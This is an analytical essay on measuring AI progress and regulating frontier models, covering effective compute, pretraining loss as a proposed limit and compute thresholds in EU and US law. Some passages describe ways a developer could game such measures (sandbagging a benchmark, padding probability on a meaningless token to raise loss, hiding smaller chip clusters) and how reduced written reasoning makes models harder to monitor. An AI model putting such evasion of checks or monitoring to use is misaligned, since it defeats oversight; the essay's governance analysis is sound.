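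Patel and Han (2026) found a similar shortfall in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, where they combined training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to about 44-fold. But using both together gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

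Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for the data to a fixed effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. Both findings can be right, because a benchmark point may correspond to a different compute factor at each part of the curve. Effects that add in benchmark points therefore don't have to multiply in compute.

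Methods can also reinforce each other, as RL and longer answers do. Multiplying their separate gains would then underestimate the combined gain. Since the error can go in either direction, there is no standard correction, and someone has to test the methods together.

### Six times a year or sixty

Researchers also use compute-equivalent gain to summarise the progress of the whole field. They ask how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the requirement falls about sixfold a year. They assume that

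capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes within one Llama generation share the same methods. On the scale used in that work, k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly factor is then e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 5.9.

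The estimated gain depends heavily on k. It is about 4× a year with the Llama 2 models alone and about 20× with Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 gives such a different estimate. They also assume that methods bring the same gain at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

A more direct approach is to choose a capability level, find the model that had reached it with the least compute by each date, and measure how quickly the compute needed falls. This generally gives higher estimates of progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate using this approach was that the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, with results ranging from 2 to 400. A separate analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 found a median factor of 16 a year across capability levels and a weighted average of nearly 60. The choice of estimate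 makes a large difference over two years, since a factor of 6 a year compounds to 36 and a factor of 60 to 3,600.

Much of the difference comes from what the two approaches measure. Tracking the model that reaches a given level with the least compute measures how quickly developers catch up with a level others have already reached. Those developers can use data from the leading models, and their compute count leaves out the compute that went into those models. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled and measured how much methods had improved at the frontier. The higher estimate also includes reasoning models running at their highest settings, without counting the extra inference compute.

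Estimates based on the model that reached each capability level with the least compute are also sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth as much compute to train. Epoch AI points out that extending this difference over a year gives a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. xAI may simply have used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI. Averaging over many capability levels reduces the effect of such cases, but a few steep lines can still pull up the mean, which is one reason it came out so far above the median.

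Epoch AI's best guess is a gain of about 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 2 and 50. This is a reasonable summary of weak evidence, but nobody can apply it as a multiplier to a particular model. Gundlach and colleagues show how much even the trend depends on the baseline architecture. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with growing compute budgets, the gain rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

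### Effective compute in company safety policies

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Larsen quotes an OpenAI policy that called for evaluations after effective compute more than doubled but didn't define the term. An Anthropic policy defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning, and gave loss on a test set as one way to track it.

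Larsen objects that even this definition doesn't specify the baseline methods or the scale of the comparison, or explain how to treat improvements that leave the loss unchanged. For example, a rule based only on loss would have shown almost no change between GPT-4o and o3, despite the large gain in capability.

Anthropic's first policy had a related problem. It required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up between evaluations, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in an October 2024 policy log entry that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish that margin. Anthropic couldn't confidently predict what a scaled-up model would be able to do, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. The sixfold figure therefore made the policy look more precise than the tests could support.

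The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer uses a multiple of effective compute as a trigger. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and adds an analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already assessed. This standard covers gains from any source, including RL, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement.

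A footnote about AI speeding up its own development still treats efficiency gains as a compute multiplier. In its example, compute and efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 81. This is only an illustration, but it works only if the two factors multiply and keep the same value as models grow.

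Larsen would base the triggers on benchmarks instead. A developer could run a cheap test regularly and carry out a full safety evaluation whenever the score rose by, say, five percentage points. A company can manipulate a benchmark score more easily than a FLOP count, but Larsen argues that effective compute has the same weakness because calculating it requires a benchmark. A company could make its model do badly on the chosen test and report that effective compute hadn't increased. Raw compute can't be manipulated this way, but it doesn't account for improvements in methods.

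### When the measure is well defined

The best defence of effective compute is that most of these problems disappear when its users specify what they are comparing. If they fix the benchmark, the older method and the amount of compute, they can measure the compute-equivalent gain as a definite number, provided the older method can reach the same score. That number also shows how much a developer would have to spend on scaling to get the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit because a gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics test isn't directly comparable to the same gain on a knowledge test. For this purpose, a rough figure for each benchmark is often enough.

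A developer comparing two pretraining recipes on the same test data can reasonably use a single compute multiplier. Many changes also improve compute efficiency by a nearly constant factor across scales. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same scaling exponent for a modern transformer (0.093) as for one without four of the improvements made since 2017 (0.089). By their curves, the gain from those improvements would grow by only about 80% over a millionfold increase in compute.

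Over a short range of compute, one multiplier is a workable approximation even for methods whose gains depend strongly on scale. The gain from switching to transformers grows by about 20% when compute doubles, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. It grows by about 90% over a tenfold increase in compute and nearly sevenfold over a thousandfold increase. Researchers can therefore apply a measured gain with little risk to a model that uses twice as much compute, but they should measure it again before applying it to one that uses a thousand times as much.

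## Pretraining loss as an alternative to counting compute

Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with effective compute. It measures how well a base model predicts text, so it improves when a developer finds better data or a better design, even if the number of operations stays the same. In the earlier invented scaling law, a run of 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss of 2.20. If better data helps as much as ten times the compute would, the same run reaches 2.10. The FLOP count is the same for both models. Loss and effective compute both differ, but to calculate effective compute, someone would first have to choose an older method as the baseline and estimate the factor of ten.

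Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better measure than compute for this reason, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute. (METR is an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.)

### Pachocki's case for a shared measure

Pachocki starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. A program can compress a text by using fewer bits for tokens to which a language model gives higher probabilities. A token with a probability of one-half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one-eighth takes three, so better predictions make the file smaller. A model needs more than grammar to predict well, because it can't reliably predict the last line of a calculation without getting the calculation right. Pachocki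 therefore believes that progress in compression is the key to understanding progress in AI.

OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used internal code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the results helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

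The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's essay. The middle column converts each loss into a typical probability assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI averages natural logarithms over tokens, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
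| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model starts producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities |

Small differences in loss compound over a passage. On a typical stretch of 20 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 is about 20 times as likely as one with a loss of 0.91 to write exactly what the programmer wrote.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's essay also names four difficulties, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists: perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it is far removed from evaluations that anyone could act on, AI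 can also progress outside pretraining, and the lowest achievable perplexity is unknown.

The floor, E in the scaling law, is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and it determines how much progress a given fall in loss represents. If the floor is 0.50, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the reducible loss. If it is 0.65, the same fall removes 58%. With the exponent of 0.1 from the invented example, the fall would be equivalent to using about 95 times as much compute with the lower floor and about 5,400 times as much with the higher one.

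### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the first rate and about one year at the second. The ratio between the rates depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for it as four to ten.

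Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, an unusually flat period. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer gw, offers an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then have used its accumulated compute for several larger runs in quick succession. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months, which was enough time for a larger run, since outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months.

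If gw is right, the sevenfold ratio mostly compares a period of delay with the catch-up that followed. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and a model with a loss of 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, only about twice METR's rate for the earlier period.

Anthropic's data partly support this explanation. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, possibly in part because it had kept falling before then. A delay at OpenAI would explain why its break is sharper, but not why Anthropic's loss also began falling faster. OpenAI's chart also doesn't show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP for comparison.

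The capability indices show no break in early 2026 to match the one in pretraining loss. nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's scores instead sped up in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and its loss was almost flat. Someone who followed only the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration and might have expected benchmark scores to speed up in early 2026.

Techkoll describes a possible reason that three METR researchers proposed in a preliminary note. Models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many tokens to solve a problem. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, but loss measures only prediction. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of tokens in 2024 and from better prediction in 2026.

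If so, loss should be a better guide to what models can do without writing out their reasoning. draganover (2026) collects evidence for this in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the finished model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The newer tokeniser has about twice as many distinct tokens, so it can usually cover the same text with fewer of them. Suppose it splits a file into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, and the new model's total loss on the file is 5% lower, at 864.5 instead of 910. The average loss per token is 0.91 for both models, so it doesn't reflect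 the improvement.

An uncorrected change of tokeniser would make GPT-4o look worse than it was, which could explain some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had since changed it again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

OpenAI also admits that it has little held-out text. All the models are tested on the same text, so luck in choosing it affects comparisons between them less than it would if each had its own. But a small sample of one company's code may not represent code in general, let alone other kinds of writing. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures loss separately on 546 kinds of text, because an average can hide large differences between them. A model could improve greatly at Python without improving on legal contracts, and OpenAI's chart would show only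 the Python improvement.

Toby Ord objects to measuring loss on code and worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. If OpenAI had greatly increased the share of code in its training data in early 2026, its models' loss on code would have fallen faster than their loss on everything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

Ivanov found similar results for code and other kinds of text, which is good evidence that loss on code isn't a peculiar measure in general. But Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models, so the results can't rule out a sudden change in OpenAI's training data. Losses on single datasets also agreed less consistently than averages over several, and OpenAI relies on one small dataset. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing losses for the same 13 models on recent prose.

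### Kaplan's objections to a limit

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. The Japanese news report *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) summarises the three objections: loss misses gains from RL, developers can change it through their training set-up or the format of the test, and a limit would push them towards more RL.

The models with equal losses but very different index scores support the first objection. Ivanov concludes from open-weight models' gains at constant loss that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with a range from 35% to 75% of the current speed. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers who couldn't lower their loss would put more effort into other ways to improve their models.

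Larsen and colleagues illustrate the second objection with an imagined model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that appear in the text. Auditors would notice that at once. A less obvious trick would be to train a model to give 10% of its probability at every position to a meaningless token. This would raise a loss of 0.76 to about 0.87, and the developer could block the token when using the model.

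Auditors with access to the model and its training code could catch this too. They could also train the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cases where it isn't clear what counts as cheating. A developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, change the tokeniser, or add data that happens to make the loss worse.

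Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would lead developers to scale up RL, which "may be a more dangerous path". Developers probably would scale up RL, since they expanded it more than tenfold from o1 to o3 even without a limit on pretraining. Whether this would be more dangerous is harder to judge, because lower pretraining loss has dangers too. draganover argues that a model that can do more without written reasoning is harder to monitor, since people who read its reasoning see less of the work. A limit on how low loss can go might therefore help keep models easier to monitor, even if it led to more RL.

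Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post also proposes placing outside evaluators in the companies, while the essays from OpenAI don't mention outside checks.

### Why a limit might still help

Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accept much of this criticism but would still welcome a limit. They think a simple version, in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, would be good but worse than some other ways of slowing AI down.

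Larsen and colleagues worry mainly that researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them in large runs. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer that waited a year could then get a sixfold gain all at once. Capability could quickly return to near its earlier trend. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research into better pretraining methods as well as training runs.

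Almost every plan to slow AI down has some version of this problem. For example, developers who moved chips away from building more capable models could later move them back. Larsen and colleagues think the delay would still be worthwhile, unless the faster progress afterwards did more harm than the extra time did good. The restrictions might also last, or developers might lift them gradually.

Post-training could continue under the limit, which would leave less unused progress to release later but also weaken the limit. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. They see this as a reason to add further restrictions rather than reject the limit. The main risk would be that companies and governments treated a limit on loss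 as sufficient, but Larsen and colleagues think an initial standard would more likely make later ones easier to agree on.

### What loss can and cannot compare

Pretraining loss is most useful for comparing successive base models from one developer, when it is measured on the same unseen text and corrected for any change of tokeniser. Under those conditions, a lower loss means the model predicts text better, whether the improvement came from more compute, better data or a new design. Loss is not a ranking of the finished systems, because the model with the higher loss may have had far better post-training.

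Developers who use private data can't compare their losses with one another. oaoage reports Kaplan's view that the slopes are still comparable, but slopes can mislead too, because text that is easy to predict starts with a lower loss, which has less room to fall. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.029 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. OpenAI's drop is five times as large in absolute terms, but relative to the starting losses, the drops are 10% for Anthropic and 16% for OpenAI. Without knowing the lowest achievable loss on each text, nobody can say whether the absolute or relative drops give the fairer comparison. Comparing when the curves bend is safer than comparing how steep they are.

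A shared test would solve much of this, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent group could easily make one. Ivanov has done something similar for 19 models from different developers, using text written after the models' training data ended and adjusting for their tokenisers. This was possible because anyone can download those models and read off their probabilities. Closed developers don't usually give the public this access to their base models, so they would have to give it to a third party. The test text would also have to stay out of their training data.

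### Whether the curve predicted any abilities

Even a perfectly measured loss doesn't indicate which abilities a model has. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI linked a loss of 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics after a model with that loss had produced some. The controlled studies had the same limitation. Du and colleagues had to test models on both sides of a loss of about 2.2 to find that MMLU scores began to rise there.

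It isn't even clear that the lower loss led to the mathematics. The model at 0.76 presumably also had newer post-training and better long reasoning than its predecessors, and OpenAI's curve can't separate their effects from that of better pretraining. A model with the same loss but 2023 post-training might have produced no notable mathematics.

The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is different because OpenAI named it in advance. The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at METR's rate for 2026, and almost three years at the earlier rate. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up after a delay, the actual time may be somewhere in between.

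OpenAI expects only "further transformative capabilities" in that range, a prediction that almost any impressive result could satisfy. To make a forecast that others could check, OpenAI would need to name a task that current models fail, the loss at which a model should first succeed, and the post-training and inference compute that model would get.

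## What a compute count still tells us about a system

Outsiders can often estimate a closed model's training compute even when its developer keeps the pretraining loss private, so a compute count would be useful even as a rough guide to capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that it is such a guide, relating compute to the highest scores models reach after post-training.

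### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang and colleagues collected the scores of about 5,000 open-weight models and tested roughly 2,000 more, covering releases from 2022 to 2026. For each model, they recorded only the compute used to pretrain its base model. Developers had post-trained these models in many ways, so models with the same pretraining compute often scored very differently.

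The team wanted to know how high a score was attainable at each level of compute. They couldn't just take the best score, because every model family contains freak results. Instead they fitted a curve that 98% of models should fall below, called the 0.98 quantile:

score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the level at which the curve starts, and L is how far it can rise. The constants a and b set where it rises and how steeply. The fitted curve is the one with the lowest total penalty, which grows by about 0.98 for each point a model scores above the curve and by 0.02 for each point a model scores below it. One model above the curve adds as much penalty as 49 models equally far below it, so about one model in 50 ends up above the fitted curve.

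These are the attainable scores at 10^24 FLOP, and what happened when the team compared the curves with later models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Some drift |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
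| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

To compare results over time, the team divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked each curve against models from the next period. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Although developers revised their post-training between periods, the best results for a given amount of pretraining hardly changed.

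Knowing a model's compute helped less than this may suggest. Across all six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the compute-based curve was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. This test is lenient because it counts how many models are above the line but not how far below it the others are.

In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Post-training seems much better at teaching a small model to solve equations than at giving it facts it has no room to store.

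Yet when the team plotted the newest mathematics scores against compute, most of the improvement was among models trained with a lot of compute. The two results are compatible because developers now train small models on far more text, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, and this takes more compute. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on as much text as Qwen3 would take 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Potential and performance

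Zhang and colleagues also found that compute predicts the best score a model can reach after post-training better than it predicts the base model's score. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than ones trained with less, but the best post-trained scores rose with compute much more consistently.

Post-training fixes trivial failures, such as answers in the wrong format. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions.

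The comparison favours the post-trained models. Each base model contributes one score, which reflects that model's quirks, while the curve summarises the best of many attempts to improve on models of similar compute. The curve also can't slope downwards, because the team required b to be zero or more. Even so, someone who wants to know how good a base model could become may learn more from its compute than from testing it as it is.

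Comparing compute is still an unreliable way to rank two finished systems, even if the 98% curve is exactly right. Suppose that models with one amount of compute score 30% on average, that models with a larger amount average 36%, and that scores in each group have a standard deviation of 12 points. The 98% curve then passes through 55% for the smaller amount and 61% for the larger. But if someone picks one model at random from each group, the model with less compute will have the higher score about 36% of the time.

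Frontier developers all try to get as much as they can from their base models, so compute should rank their models better than it ranks those on a public leaderboard. On GPQA Diamond, a curve of the same shape also fitted closed models whose compute is known. But a new method can raise the whole curve, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate would then be too low until someone refitted the curve.

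### What a count leaves out

In a 2025 joint analysis, Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter described how counting FLOP leads people to misjudge modern models. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of all training compute, so it hardly mattered how anyone counted the rest.

Compute counts usually add pretraining and post-training FLOP as if each operation contributed equally to capability. But in the step from GPT-4o to o1, a small amount of RL improved capability far more than the same compute would have in pretraining. A regulator couldn't correct for this by giving all RL operations a single higher weight, because the gain from RL depends heavily on the base model and the training recipe.

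Distillation uses compute to train a teacher model, generate its outputs, and train a student model on them. Compute counts usually include only the student's training. For example, Meta trained the two smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one, Behemoth, whose compute would not appear in the smaller models' counts.

When developers use models to prepare training material, it is similarly unclear which of that work counts as training the final model. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite existing text. For Kimi K2, the Chinese developer Moonshot used models to generate practice environments for RL, including the tools, tasks and grading rules.

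Reward models grade answers during reinforcement learning when a simple program can't. Building one can involve generating millions of answers and training on them, and compute counts usually leave out the compute this takes. OpenAI researchers partly credited a grading model, which they called a "universal verifier", for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Some of these omissions are small. Leaving out a quarter of the compute rarely matters when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Leaving out a teacher model's training compute matters much more, because it can be ten or a hundred times the student's. Tools and long reasoning add to what a system can do after training has ended, so a more complete count of training compute wouldn't capture their effect.

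Epoch AI notes that regulators could revise their thresholds now and then if better pretraining methods were the only change. It is harder to account for the new stages that developers keep adding to training, because nobody knows how much each contributes or how they interact.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The count is cumulative and covers more than pretraining and post-training. Recital 111 of the Act lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what it includes. The Commission's 30% tolerance matters only for models close to the threshold.

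Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission can also designate a model with less compute if its capabilities or impact are comparable, and can amend the compute threshold.

California set its threshold ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, which took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). These companies must have a safety framework for their frontier models and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using those models internally (California Legislature, *CA SB53*).

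Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, they excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The California Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions every year but can't make them.

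New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law.

Several people proposed changes in 2026, but the 10^26 threshold was still in place in California and New York in early December. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for future legislation on baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California has to make.

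### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases much less. According to 机器之心, these included models that had advanced the frontier, and McCandlish added that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind Claude. Compute thresholds at that level could therefore miss some of the models they were written for.

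The figure includes RL, according to a clarification by McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The state laws would therefore not treat these models as frontier models, even with all of Anthropic's post-training counted.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, though. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and he guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. That would put the strongest Claude models above 10^26 and some slightly weaker ones, which had also advanced the frontier when they appeared, below it. Only a few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI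 Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If Nesov is right, Sacks's figure is only about three times too high for Fable 5.

Kaplan argues that better methods have contributed more than compute to recent gains. It predicts that a developer might therefore be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Much of that compute never appears in the count for a released model, so a company could be among the world's largest users of compute and still release a model with a modest FLOP count.

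Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would bring many of these models back under the law, but the benefit might not last. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. At threefold improvement a year, this would take about two years, and at tenfold, one year. A fixed threshold meant to catch a given level of danger will therefore become outdated as methods improve.

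The disclosure also complicates efforts to police AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips, which is what worries backslashN. At 300 trillion operations per second per chip, the speed implied by the Olmo 3 records, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,900. Inspectors would have a much harder time finding every cluster of the smaller size. By Nesov's estimates, newer methods need about a third as much compute as before, so a developer could now match Fable 5 with roughly 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would still be difficult to hide, but each further improvement in methods would reduce the compute needed and make hiding it easier.

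### Whether an imperfect filter is good enough

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, regulators can know it early, and outsiders can verify it. They think a model above the threshold should face reporting requirements and closer testing, and that the test results should help decide which safeguards it needs, rather than the FLOP count alone.

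Epoch AI defends compute metrics on similar grounds. It argues that they could serve as a filter to identify which models deserve scrutiny, which is much easier than predicting exactly what a model can do. Testing a few weak models unnecessarily is tolerable, but the filter fails if it misses a dangerous one.

The curves from Zhang and colleagues give this argument some support, since they describe the best performance models reach with a given amount of compute. If that ceiling is low and stable, regulators can safely ignore the models beneath it. That may be true of tasks that depend on broad knowledge. In mathematics, the ceiling has risen too fast to rely on. Hacking also depends on multi-step reasoning, so regulators worried about it should probably expect something similar.

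Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and because regulators who set a threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. The failed and after-the-fact predictions in earlier sections support this. Hooker prefers thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

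Hooker later argued that larger models aren't reliably better. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a public leaderboard and found that the answer depends on the task. On MATH Level 5, many models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best small model released by the same date, but this was less common on MMLU-Pro.

Events support Hooker's specific point about fixed numbers. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, its threshold of 10^26 already misses models that legislators would have wanted to include. But this is an argument against a high threshold that only new legislation can change, and Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to update their thresholds. The Claude disclosure weakens the case for compute thresholds less under the EU system, which has a lower threshold and a way to designate models below it.

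Lower thresholds cover more companies. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Sacks estimates that the leading models use about a hundred times that much compute, and objects that a limit of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and could help the richest laboratories. A revenue test like California's could exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

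Regulators could also set rules for companies instead of individual models, as Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep coming from those who spend the most on compute. Anthropic's figures cast doubt on this link for single training runs, but not for whole companies. Company-level rules would also avoid some arguments about whether the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model counts towards a particular model's total. They would do little about smaller groups or individuals who copy or distil a powerful model.

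### Three systems, ranked

Three made-up systems show how much the choice of measure matters. System A's base model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, and its developer did little post-training. System B's has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, but its developer then used half as much compute on RL as on pretraining. System C's has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the system was then trained to reason on 10 billion tokens of solutions generated by System B.

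The compute figures below follow from the six-operations rule. The losses come from the invented scaling law at the start, assuming all three developers used equally good data and tested on the same text. The benchmark and index scores are assumptions chosen to match the patterns in the evidence.

| | A: large base model | B: heavy RL | C: distilled from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
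| Pretraining and post-training | 1.21 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| The same, including the teacher | 1.21 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining loss | 2.01 | 2.09 | 2.15 |
| Knowledge test | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Mathematics test | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Capability index | 142 | 150 | 146 |

Training compute, pretraining loss and the knowledge test all rank the systems in the order A, B, C. On the mathematics test and the index, the order is B, C, A, so A comes last despite having 45 times as much training compute as C. A ranking by effective compute would match either the loss or the index, depending on which one the user chose for the conversion.

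Adding the teacher's compute to C's count ranks C above B, even though C is worse than B on every test. Any student would rank above its teacher on this method, because its count would include all the compute the teacher needed plus its own training. Counting only the compute that B used to write the solutions adds too little. At two operations per parameter per token, it comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of C's total.

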